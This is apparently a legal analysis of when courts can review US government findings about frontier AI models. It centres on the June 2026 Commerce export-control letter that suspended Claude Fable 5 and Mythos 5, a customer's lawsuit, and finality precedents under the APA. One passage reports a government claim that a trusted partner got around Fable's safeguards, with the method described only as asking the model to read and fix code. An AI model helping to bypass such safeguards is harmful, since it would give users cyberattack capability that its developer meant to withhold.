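However, the exemption covers only the use of powers under the export-control Act, not everything the Commerce Department does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is also part of Commerce, but if it published a finding without using any of those powers, section 4821 would not protect the finding. The developer would then have to show that the finding was final.

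### The Fable and Mythos letter

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic announced two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes Fable as essentially Mythos with added safeguards for public use. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

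The directive was an is-informed letter, in which Commerce tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. The requirement takes effect without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter was far broader. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick signed it and that it required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access either model.

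Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to a customer's complaint that TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026) summarises. HSF Kramer also reports this figure, but Anthropic's statement gives the time of receipt and no deadline. *Export Regulations in Action* (Cassidy, 2026) lists the penalties for breaking export rules as up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation in a criminal case, and up to the greater of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction in an administrative case. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

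The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the government's position, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and repair the flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses.

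No known document shows that Commerce measured either model against a stated capability threshold. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the Center did make a capability finding, Commerce based a restriction on it without stating the finding to Anthropic.

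Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown, it granted no exemption for Fable 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the controls began, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

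The 12 June letter would probably have passed *Bennett*'s test. A cabinet secretary had signed it, it took effect the same day, and it created a licensing duty backed by criminal penalties. Under *Sackett*, the Department's willingness to negotiate afterwards would not have made it tentative. But Commerce issued the letter under the export-control Act, so it could be final and still be exempt from APA review.

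### Doubts about Commerce's authority

The letter cited two sources of authority. Section 4817(b)(1) of the export-control Act concerns interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

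The second ground fits the letter poorly because the regulation covers a limited set of countries, while the letter applied to every foreign national. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for finding a risk, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

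The first ground also has a procedural problem. Section 4817 requires the government to identify emerging technologies through a process involving several departments. Kessler testified that the letter had not gone through interagency review, and said none was required. It is unclear whether officials had ever put AI models of this kind through the process.

The central question was whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The user gets answers to prompts but never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. According to Mayer Brown, BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought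 existing law did not cover it.

Commerce had two plausible replies. One is that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, so access amounts to a transfer. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that the regulations do not treat showing a foreign national a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that some answers may themselves be controlled "technology" if they contain information needed for a cyberattack tool. The essay objects that Commerce restricted the models and did not mention individual answers. Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework at least facially plausible, but wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

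Commerce's reading of its powers was therefore open to serious doubt. In an ordinary APA case, a judge would have decided independently what "export" means, since *Chevron* no longer applies. But because of section 4821, a challenger had to find another way to put the question to a court.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, in the federal trial court in Washington. The defendants included Lutnick, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

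MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion alleged the directive exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and violated the APA. Legion argued that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. It asked the court to set the directive aside and to restore its access while the case continued. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

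Because Legion was a customer, it also had to show, like the ranchers in *Bennett*, that the government had caused its loss. It alleged that Anthropic had taken "no independent action" and had cut off access only because it feared penalties. This argument was strong because the letter left Anthropic very little choice.

The APA claim was weaker. Legion could have argued that section 4821 exempts only functions exercised "under this subchapter", and that a letter outside Commerce's statutory powers does not qualify. A judge might have hesitated to accept this, because any challenger could then avoid the exemption by alleging that Commerce had misread the Act.

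The government had not responded to Legion's suit by 24 June, the day after Legion filed it, and no later response is known. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers, Spencer Fane. No judge is known to have ruled on the government's authority, on the APA exemption or on whether the withdrawal made the case moot.

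If Legion had continued, the government would very likely have argued that there was nothing left for the court to stop. In a case about noncitizens serving in the armed forces, the D.C. Circuit (2025) dismissed an appeal as moot because the Defense Department had rescinded the disputed policy. The court saw no sign that the Department had done so to evade review.

Legion could have relied on *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government had taken him off the No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on for the same reasons. Commerce likewise withdrew the licence requirement without, as far as is known, admitting that it lacked the power to impose it. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did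 not follow the pathway in the June executive order. The government could have answered that the letter concerned only two named models and one dispute about safeguards, which the parties had settled. Either side could have won, but the courts could not have fully resolved the matter in 18 days.

### Suing without the APA

A developer can still bring constitutional claims when a statute bars APA review. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to bar such claims. Section 4821 lists parts of the APA and does not mention the Constitution.

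A developer could make two constitutional arguments in a case like this one. It could claim that officials denied it due process if they restricted its model without explaining the evidence or allowing it to respond. It could also claim that a model's answers are speech. Legion made a related argument about "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from controls under the emergency powers statute. A judge could not set a finding aside on either constitutional ground merely because the evaluators chose a poor test.

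Section 4821 also removes the waiver of government immunity in section 702, so a developer cannot rely on that waiver against an export-control decision. The usual solution is to sue the responsible official for an order to stop, because courts do not treat an act that is unconstitutional or outside the official's statutory powers as an act of the government when deciding immunity. A developer should therefore name the Secretary as a defendant, as Legion did.

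The remaining route is a claim that the agency acted beyond its statutory power, which lawyers call *ultra vires* review. The Supreme Court held that this review is narrow in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a private landowner had challenged a licence to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The review statute allowed only parties to the licensing proceeding to sue, and the Court held that neither challenger qualified. They argued that they could sue anyway because the Commission had no power to grant the licence. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last attempt in American football. He wrote that it succeeds only when an agency has acted entirely outside its powers and "contrary to a *specific prohibition*" in a statute.

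The Fable letter shows how hard that standard is to meet. The best objection to the letter was that Commerce had stretched the word "export" to cover something it had long treated as a service. That objection is that the Act does not authorise the letter, but the Court requires a provision that forbids it. The closest thing to a specific prohibition was the exemption for informational materials, but that exemption limits the emergency powers statute, and Commerce had relied on the export-control Act. A judge could therefore have thought Commerce's reading was wrong and still ruled against the developer.

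An earlier case ended similarly. Defense Distributed wanted to publish gun design files online, and the State Department treated the posting as an export under its arms-control rules. According to Midpage's case summary, *Defense Distributed v. United States*, the challengers' claim that the Department had exceeded its authority failed at the preliminary injunction stage because they had not shown that it acted without any colourable basis.

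HSF Kramer concludes from Anthropic's experience that negotiating with regulators may work faster than suing them. That is probably right for an export-control letter, but the developer negotiates from a weak position when both sides know a court is unlikely to do much.

A developer that expects an export restriction to follow a finding may have more reason to challenge the finding early. Suppose the NSA Director finds that a model has crossed the cyber threshold, and Commerce then uses that finding to justify an is-informed letter. The APA probably covers the Director's finding but does not cover the letter. A developer that waits for the restriction, as lawyers would often advise, may lose its only chance to have a judge examine the evidence under the APA's ordinary standards. A developer that sues early would still have to show that the Director's finding was final before Commerce acted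 on it.

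## Checking whether the agency has finished deciding

*Bennett*'s first condition is that the finding marks the end of the agency's decision-making. A model evaluation produces several documents before anyone signs a finding: test logs and scores, a staff report, perhaps a draft for the developer to comment on, and a preliminary finding. Any of them might contain a statement that the model exceeds the threshold. To decide whether that statement meets this condition, judges look mainly at who wrote it and what the agency still has to do.

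### Test results and staff reports

The closest parallel to a raw test result comes from a dispute about fireworks. From 2014 to 2018, Consumer Product Safety Commission staff tested samples of fireworks imported by Jake's Fireworks. About a third appeared to contain too much explosive, which would make them illegal to sell. The Commission's Compliance Office sent the company notices that reported the results, asked it to destroy the stock, and warned of fines and criminal liability. The company alleged that fear of penalties had kept it from selling more than $2.6 million worth of fireworks.

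The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three nearby states, held that the notices were not final. In *Jake's Fireworks Inc. v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Motz (2024) explained that only the Commission itself can rule a product illegal, and that it had not delegated that power to the Compliance Office. Because the notices failed the first condition, the court did not consider whether they had legal consequences. Some notices stated that the fireworks "must be destroyed within 90 days", but the court read this deadline as advice because the office had no authority to issue orders. In May 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Capriel 2025, *Justices Decline Fireworks Co.'s Challenge To CPSC Notices*).

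A capability score is even further from a decision if the evaluators report only the number without applying a threshold. The fireworks ruling could bear directly on the federal cyber threshold, since a developer might sue in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The Fourth Circuit also treats finality as a limit on a court's power, so a judge must dismiss a premature suit even if the government does not object. The D.C. Circuit treats finality as a requirement for a claim under the APA.

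Even when a staff report draws a conclusion, which a score does not, the agency may not have finished deciding. In the D.C. Circuit's 2003 ruling in *Reliable Automatic Sprinkler Co., Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, according to FindLaw's text, compliance officials had written to a manufacturer that they intended "to make the preliminary determination" that its fire sprinkler heads were a substantial hazard, and had asked for voluntary corrective action. The court found neither of *Bennett*'s conditions met. The Commission could not make a binding determination without a formal hearing, and it had not even filed the complaint that would start one.

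The manufacturer also argued that sprinklers in commercial buildings were not "consumer products", so the Commission had no power over them and a court could say so immediately. The judges replied that no special rule lets a company challenge an agency's authority early. Whether the sprinklers fitted the definition depended partly on facts, and the manufacturer could still persuade the Commission that they did not. A developer that disputes whether its model is a "frontier" model can expect the same answer while officials are still considering the question.

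### Firm opinions from staff

Telemarketers use soundboard software to talk to customers by playing recorded clips. In 2009 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote in a letter that, in the opinion of staff, the rules on robocalls did not prohibit the practice. By 2016 staff had learned that some telemarketers were using the software to run several calls at once. The same official revoked the letter and gave the industry six months to comply with the rules. A trade association sued.

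In *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (Wilkins, 2018), the D.C. Circuit held, two to one, that the 2016 letter failed the first condition, and did not decide the second. The official had repeatedly described the conclusion as the staff's view. FTC regulations let the Commission disregard staff advice, and the association could still ask the Commission itself for an opinion.

The association also argued that the letter would devastate its members' businesses. Wilkins answered that harm to an industry does not affect whether an agency has finished deciding. Otherwise, a paralegal's personal opinion might count as final action if enough money depended on it. A developer whose customers leave after an adverse staff report therefore cannot use those losses to satisfy the first condition.

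Judge Millett dissented, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *When Is Agency Action Final for Purposes of Judicial Review?*. Staff had told an industry to largely shut down by a fixed date and had offered no internal appeal, so Millett considered the agency's process finished in every way that mattered. "If agencies want to give advice, they should speak in advisory terms," the judge wrote. The legal blog commented that agencies have every incentive to create legal risk through documents that courts cannot review, but that allowing lawsuits over every staff letter would be unworkable. The dissent is probably a developer's best source of arguments against an emphatic staff letter, though it is not the law in Washington.

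### Drafts and preliminary findings

Evaluators may send the developer a draft and ask for comments. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did something similar in February 2010, when it wrote to fifteen makers and distributors of ear candles, hollow waxed tubes that people place in the ear and light at the other end. It warned that the candles appeared to be unapproved medical devices and asked the companies to stop selling them. It also invited them to submit information, which it said it would "evaluate" and then "decide whether your product may be legally marketed".

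In *Holistic Candlers and Consumers Association v. Food & Drug Administration*, Garland (2012) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the letters met neither condition. The FDA had not yet made the decision it had announced. According to the manufacturers, an official had told one of them at a meeting that the agency did not intend to approve ear candles. This did not help their case, because FDA regulations provide that an employee's oral statements do not bind the agency, and the same official had ended the meeting by promising to evaluate the company's response. A developer that hears from an evaluator that its score "won't change" should ask for that in writing from someone with authority to decide.

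The ear-candle opinion contrasts these letters with ones that the EPA sent to pesticide makers in the 1980s. The EPA had stated without qualification that it could require new labels without a hearing, demanded immediate compliance, and given no sign that it would reconsider. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ciba-Geigy v. EPA* (1986) that the EPA's position was final. The court has also accepted that several documents can together amount to a final position when none would do so alone. It refused to combine documents in the sprinkler case because the statute required a hearing first. Executive Order 14409 describes no such hearing, so a developer could try to argue that a score, a covering letter and a later instruction together amount to a final position.

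A preliminary finding signed by the head of the agency may still not count as a final decision. In July 1973 the FTC's commissioners issued a complaint saying they had "reason to believe" eight oil companies were competing unfairly. Five days earlier, a senator had published a preliminary FTC staff report on the industry, over the Commission's objection that it had neither evaluated nor approved the report. Standard Oil of California sued, alleging that the commissioners had given in to political pressure over gasoline shortages and had no real evidence.

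In *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Commission's complaint against the company was not final. The Court called it "a threshold determination that further inquiry is warranted", using "threshold" in its ordinary sense of a starting point. The company could still contest the charges before an administrative law judge, then before the full Commission, and then in court. The case predates *Bennett*, but its reasoning covers both conditions, because the complaint was not definitive and had no legal effect beyond the burden of answering it. The government would rely on this case if the Director of the NSA signed a finding only to open a fuller evaluation.

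The Court did accept that the complaint was "agency action", quoting a congressional document that defines the term to include supporting findings and conclusions. It added that Standard Oil might be able to challenge the decision to issue the complaint when a court reviewed the final order. Justice Stevens doubted that this later review would help the company. If the Commission won, no court would excuse the company because the early evidence had been weak, and if the company won, it would have nothing left to challenge. A developer faces a similar risk when a flawed first test leads to a better-supported second one.

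### A signed determination

A May 2026 Eighth Circuit case gives a clear example of a finished agency decision. It concerned devices that make a vehicle's high-mounted brake light pulse four times before it stays on. After an investigation of more than four years, the Acting Chief Counsel of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told two distributors by letter that the devices took vehicles out of compliance with a federal standard requiring "steady burning" lights. Grasz (2026), in *Brake Plus NWA, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation*, found that the letters met the first condition. The Chief Counsel had delegated authority to issue authoritative interpretations, the agency had answered the question it set out to investigate, and nothing in the letters suggested that the answer was tentative. The judges split two to one on legal consequences, but the dissenting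 judge agreed that the agency had finished deciding.

The fireworks notices and the brake-light letters both told a company that its product broke a federal rule. The cases came out differently mostly because the officials who wrote the documents had different levels of authority. The letter to one brake-light distributor, Brake Plus, was a finished decision even though the court had no evidence that the agency had contacted the company during the investigation. An agency could therefore complete a finding about a developer's model without consulting the developer, for instance by relying on tests of a similar model.

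Under Executive Order 14409, a finding from the Director of the NSA would resemble the Chief Counsel's letter much more closely than a finding from an evaluator at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would. But to learn who decides, courts start with an agency's statutes and regulations, and the White House framework is unpublished. If Axios's sources are right that various officials carry out the reviews, a developer may not know which official has the authority to decide. Without published rules, a judge would have to rely more on the wording of the finding and on how officials treated it afterwards.

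### Whether retesting keeps a finding open

The Supreme Court held in *Sackett* and *Hawkes* that an agency's ability to change its mind does not make a definitive decision tentative. The government could still argue that no capability finding is ever finished, because developers keep retraining and patching their models and evaluators keep retesting them. The Court rejected the general form of this argument, which, if accepted in full, would put every such finding beyond review under the APA. Lower courts apply the holding broadly. A 2024 Fourth Circuit opinion, included in Syfert's list of rulings that cite *Hawkes*, cites a workers' compensation decision that was final even though the Labor Department could reopen it at any time. The D.C. Circuit has likewise dismissed as "boilerplate" an agency's vague statement that it might issue further guidance if it received more information.

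An agency's finding about one version of a model is complete for that version even if the developer retrains the model, because the agency's answer about the retrained model will be a new decision.

A promised retest leaves a finding tentative when the agency has postponed its answer about the *same* version until the retest is done. A useful check is what would happen if the developer did nothing. If the ear-candle makers had ignored the FDA's letters, the agency would still have had to decide whether to act, but if the Sacketts had ignored the EPA's order, they would still have had a duty to restore the land. So a finding that ends "we may retest this model if new information emerges" is probably complete, while one that ends "we will repeat the cyber tests in January and then issue a determination" is not.

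The question is harder if officials treat the model as covered immediately but schedule a retest in thirty days. The developer can argue that the agency has finished deciding how to treat the model for those thirty days. The same argument would matter for provisional orders such as those in the proposed FRONTIER Act. A judge might prefer to wait a month for the retest, but the developer's position would improve if the agency kept postponing it. The *Soundboard* majority noted that the trade association was not "trapped without recourse" by indefinite delay, and a developer whose model stayed under restrictions through a series of retests could argue that it was trapped.

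### Internal appeals and reconsideration

A developer that receives a signed determination may be able to appeal to a more senior official. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993) sets out when the developer must do so before suing. R. Gordon Darby, who built and managed rental housing in South Carolina, had used a financing scheme that got around a limit on federal mortgage insurance. An administrative law judge barred him from federal programmes for 18 months. The housing department's regulations allowed either side to ask the Secretary for review within 15 days, but Darby sued without requesting review.

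The justices ruled unanimously for Darby. Under the APA, a party must use an internal appeal first only in two situations:

- a statute expressly requires the appeal; or
- the agency's own rule requires the appeal and also suspends the decision while the appeal is under way.

The government argued that the department's regulations suspended the sanction during an appeal, but that was not enough because no rule required the appeal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual* gives government lawyers the same test for agency rules, so they should expect a developer to rely on it.

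No known public document requires an internal appeal from a finding under Executive Order 14409. The unpublished framework might contain such a requirement, but the government would have trouble enforcing it against a developer that had never seen it. The Court explained in *Darby* that Congress wanted parties to "know precisely what administrative steps were required" before they could sue.

The APA does not require a developer to ask the same officials to reconsider, and doing so can make a lawsuit premature. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Darby* that, under its earlier decision in *ICC v. Locomotive Engineers* (1987), a request that a party actually files makes the order non-final while the request is pending. If a developer sues before the agency has ruled on its request, a court may dismiss the suit for that reason alone. It is less clear whether an email pointing out an error in the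 test settings counts as such a request. A developer that wants to keep talking to evaluators without giving up its right to sue should avoid calling the conversation a petition for reconsideration.

When officials refuse to reconsider a finding, it becomes reviewable again only if it was final before the request. Standard Oil asked the FTC to withdraw its complaint and argued that the FTC's refusal completed the process. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the company had "mistaken exhaustion for finality." Standard Oil had used up its options inside the agency on that point, but the complaint had only started the case.

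A trial judge dismissed the first lawsuit by Jake's Fireworks, filed in 2019, partly because the company could ask the Compliance Office for an informal hearing. The company asked, and the office refused, describing the notices as "an initial determination in the Commission's process". The company sued again and lost again, because the Commission still had not ruled. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025, about six years after the first lawsuit, no court had decided whether the fireworks contained too much explosive.

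Officials may also agree to reconsider the finding. If they withdraw it and reopen the evaluation, the developer has nothing final to challenge. A federal trial court in Washington applied this principle to a reopened case in a ruling that Syfert quotes. If officials review the evidence and confirm the finding, the developer can challenge the confirmed version, as the peat companies did in *Hawkes* after their appeal within the Corps.

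### Marks of a finished decision

Counsel should first check who signed, and then find the document that gives that person power to decide. A senior title is not enough. An associate director signed the soundboard letters, and the court compared regulations in which the FTC "has delegated" a power to staff with the one in which it only "has authorized" them to give advice. A developer should ask the agency for its delegation in writing, since a refusal would suggest that the evaluators were speaking only for themselves.

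A stated effective date suggests that officials expect people to act on the finding, but it cannot make up for a missing signature. The 2016 soundboard letter gave an exact effective date and still was not final. Counsel should also look for any step the agency has promised to take. Phrases such as "initial determination" and "will evaluate" count against finality, especially when they match the agency's real procedures. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission issues an order, it calls the document a "final decision and order" and tells the company what it "shall" do.

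An agency document that does not appear final on its own can count as final if other officials rely on it. The D.C. Circuit has treated guidance as final where it bound an agency's field staff and the state authorities that issued permits. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed fishermen to challenge warning letters after National Park Service officers had relied on them to order the fishermen to stop fishing. Courts also consider how the agency later treats its action. For a developer under the White House framework, the best evidence may be the government's messages naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials will find it hard to argue that nobody has decided whether a model is covered if they are already choosing who may use it because it is covered.

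## Checking whether the finding has legal consequences

*Bennett*'s second condition requires a finding to determine rights or obligations, or to have legal consequences. A court may refuse to review a finding that does not meet this condition, even if the agency has completed, signed and published it. This condition would probably decide most disputes over capability findings. In three of the cases below, the government argued only that the finding had no legal effect and did not contest that the agency had finished deciding. It won two of them.

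Legal effects include a new duty, exposure to a higher penalty, and a limit on what another agency may do. Lost customers, a lower share price, and pressure to cooperate are practical effects. They help a developer show standing, since lost sales are a concrete injury, but they do not make a finding final. Legal and practical effects can be hard to tell apart because many findings affect a company through other people's reactions, and only some of those people are legally required to react.

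### Two carcinogen classifications

In January 1993 the EPA published a report that classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and linked it to about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. Cigarette makers, a growers' cooperative and other tobacco businesses sued. In 1998 a trial judge in North Carolina agreed that the EPA had wrongly kept the industry off an advisory committee and had reached its conclusion arbitrarily, and struck out six chapters of the report.

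The companies lost that victory on appeal to the Fourth Circuit in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corporation v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2002). The trial judge had held the report final because of its immediate practical effects. The General Services Administration, for example, had partly relied on it when banning tobacco in its vehicles. The appeals judges looked instead to the 1986 statute behind the report, in which Congress had asked the EPA for research on indoor air and denied it the power to run "any regulatory program". They added that other agencies were "free to embrace or disregard the Report", so a tobacco ban was the choice of whichever agency imposed it. They also feared that ruling otherwise would let companies sue over almost anything the government published.

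The judges conceded that the industry's exclusion from the committee was unexplained and that the report affected "the livelihood of thousands", but neither point made the report reviewable. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* summarises the failed argument that a business ought to be able to contest in court a federal statement that its product causes cancer, because such a statement can severely damage the business. A developer whose customers leave after an adverse capability report would make much the same argument.

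A manufacturer had succeeded on this point about a year earlier, in the D.C. Circuit's *Tozzi v. U.S. Department of Health & Human Services* (2001). The Department had moved dioxin from the "reasonably anticipated" category to the "known" category in its Report on Carcinogens. Burning PVC plastic releases dioxin, and environmental groups were pressing hospitals to stop using PVC. The manufacturer, Brevet Industries, made disposable plastic connectors for open-heart surgery, and more than 95% of its sales depended on hospitals continuing to use PVC.

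The Department pointed out that its report was "for informational purposes only" and that it took no action of its own against a listed substance. The D.C. Circuit still found that the report had legal effect, because existing regulations imposed duties based on the list. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required manufacturers to label every listed substance as a carcinogen and laboratories to adopt special procedures for the "known" ones. Mining rules and some state rules also referred to the list. The court also noted that the Department could not remove a substance from the list without repeating the elaborate listing procedure.

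OSHA's rules applied automatically to a listed substance, whereas the General Services Administration read the EPA's report and decided for itself how to respond. That largely explains why the two cases had different outcomes. A lawyer assessing a capability finding should therefore search federal and state rules for references to it. A disclaimer on the cover of the finding won't protect the agency from a challenge if another regulator has already imposed duties based on the result.

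Brevet's success also helps developers because the duties the court identified all fell on others, such as laboratories and mine operators. Brevet's own injury was lost business, which the court counted towards standing, observing that a damaging term such as "carcinogen" makes economic harm far more likely. A developer might similarly rely on duties that a finding imposes on its customers. For instance, if bank regulators required banks to take extra precautions before using any model above the cyber threshold, a finding about one model would have legal effect even though it required nothing of the developer.

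Brevet then lost on the merits because the court deferred to the Department's reading of its own listing criteria. Even so, industry groups have since used the same route. In *Styrene Information & Research Ctr. v. Sebelius* (2013), a trade group and a container manufacturer brought an APA suit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia over the listing of styrene.

### Reports that bind nobody

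Georgina Joshi and her four passengers died in April 2006 when the plane she was flying crashed near an airport in Indiana. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not make safety rules, concluded that Joshi was the probable cause. Her father hired an engineering firm, whose reconstruction suggested that another aircraft had forced her to take evasive action. The Board considered and rejected this evidence.

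In *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2015), Joshi asked the D.C. Circuit to review the Board's conclusion, alleging reputational, financial and emotional harm. The court held that even if he had suffered these harms, they were practical rather than legal consequences. He had sued under an aviation statute that allows review of the Board's final orders, not under the APA, but the court applied the same two conditions. It gave weight to the Board's rules, which state that an investigation does not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and to a statute that bars the Board's accident reports from civil damages suits.

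A developer could try to distinguish *Joshi* on that last point, though this is unlikely to be enough. No comparable statute appears to keep capability findings out of court, so the victim of a cyberattack might use such a finding as evidence in a damages suit against the developer. But the tobacco companies also feared that the EPA's report would make them more vulnerable to liability, and the Fourth Circuit answered that no statute penalized ignoring the report.

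A developer that has sold shares to the public may also have to tell investors about an adverse finding. Securities law would require the disclosure because the news matters to investors, and would require it equally if a private evaluator such as METR had produced the result. A judge would therefore probably regard the disclosure as another effect of bad news rather than a legal consequence of the finding.

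The father's best precedent concerned the Federal Aviation Administration's findings that a proposed structure near an airport would be a hazard. These findings are technically only advice, yet the D.C. Circuit has reviewed them since 1979. The court explained in *Joshi* that the aviation agency intends its advice to affect construction, and that the Federal Communications Commission relies on it when deciding whether to let a broadcaster build. The hazard cases would help a developer if a licensing agency regularly relied on capability findings without having to follow them. They are hard to reconcile with *Flue-Cured*, in which the Fourth Circuit gave no weight to other agencies' reliance on a report because they were free to ignore it. A developer with a choice of courts would therefore prefer to sue in Washington rather than in Maryland, which is in the Fourth Circuit.

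A government label can do considerable practical harm without becoming reviewable, as in the Sixth Circuit's *Parsons v. United States Department of Justice* (2017). In 2011 the FBI's National Gang Intelligence Center described Juggalos, as fans of the band Insane Clown Posse call themselves, as "a loosely-organized hybrid gang". One fan alleged that a Tennessee trooper had detained him because his truck carried the band's logo. Another said an Army recruiter had told him to remove or cover his tattoos, and the band alleged that local police had caused a venue to cancel its concert.

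The same court had earlier found that the fans had standing, but it now held that the label was not final agency action, because no official had to follow or even consider the report. The fans argued that *Flue-Cured* was different because Congress had expressly denied the EPA regulatory power. The Sixth Circuit called that distinction "immaterial", so an agency may be able to keep an informational report out of court even without such an express denial. Lawfare's *What Are 'Juggalos' and Why Are They Marching Against the FBI?* contrasts the label with the State Department's terrorist designations, which make it a felony to give a designated group material support.

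The court wrote that it had found no case in which an informational report had legal consequences, although *Tozzi* is arguably one. It explained that an agency action has legal consequences if it exposes someone to civil or criminal liability, settles their legal rights or obligations, or binds an agency or other government actors. The gang label did none of these. The court left open the possibility that the fans could bring constitutional claims against the individual officers who had mistreated them.

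The closest match to a published table of model scores may be an EPA guide that ranked respirators. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit held the guide unreviewable in *Industrial Safety Equipment Association v. EPA*. The court later explained that a respirator's rank had not triggered duties under any other rule. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation ranked models by skill at cyberattack, the developer of the top model probably could not challenge the ranking in court either, however its customers reacted.

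### A letter that exposed its recipient to higher penalties

The company Rhea Lana runs and franchises temporary sales of used children's clothes and toys. People who supply goods can help staff the sales without pay in return for shopping before the sales open to the public. In August 2013, a district director at the Labor Department wrote to the company that these helpers were employees and that it was breaking the minimum-wage law. The Department imposed no penalty, but the director warned that future violations would bring civil penalties of up to $1,100 each.

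In *Rhea Lana, Inc. v. Department of Labor* (2016), decided three days after *Hawkes*, the D.C. Circuit held that a letter telling a company it was violating wage law was final because it exposed the company to penalties it might not otherwise have faced. The court agreed with the government that the letter created no new duty, since the company had always had to obey the law. But the statute reserved civil penalties for repeated or wilful violations, and a Department regulation treated an employer as acting knowingly if a responsible official had advised it that its conduct was unlawful.

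Government lawyers argued that ignoring advice was only one factor in deciding whether a violation was wilful. The court refused to defer to this reading because the Department had adopted it only for the lawsuit and it contradicted what the director had told the company. The court found it enough that the regulation could bear the meaning the Department had given it in the letter, and did not finally decide what the regulation meant. The government also argued that penalties were too uncertain, because the Department would first have to bring a case and win it. The judges answered that the EPA would have had to do the same in *Sackett*.

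A developer should look for any rule that increases a company's liability once it has received official notice. Suppose a statute set higher fines for *knowingly* releasing a model above a threshold, and a regulation treated a threshold finding as proof of knowledge. A finding would have legal consequences under *Rhea Lana* even if it did not require the developer to do anything. Without such a rule, the developer could argue only that the finding might later be used as evidence against it. The developer should also keep anything officials write about the effect of a finding, because the government may have trouble contradicting those statements in court.

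### The greenhouse-gas endangerment finding

In December 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding did not limit anyone's emissions, but section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards for new vehicles once it makes such a finding about a pollutant they emit. According to *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2012), the finding in effect forced the EPA to regulate.

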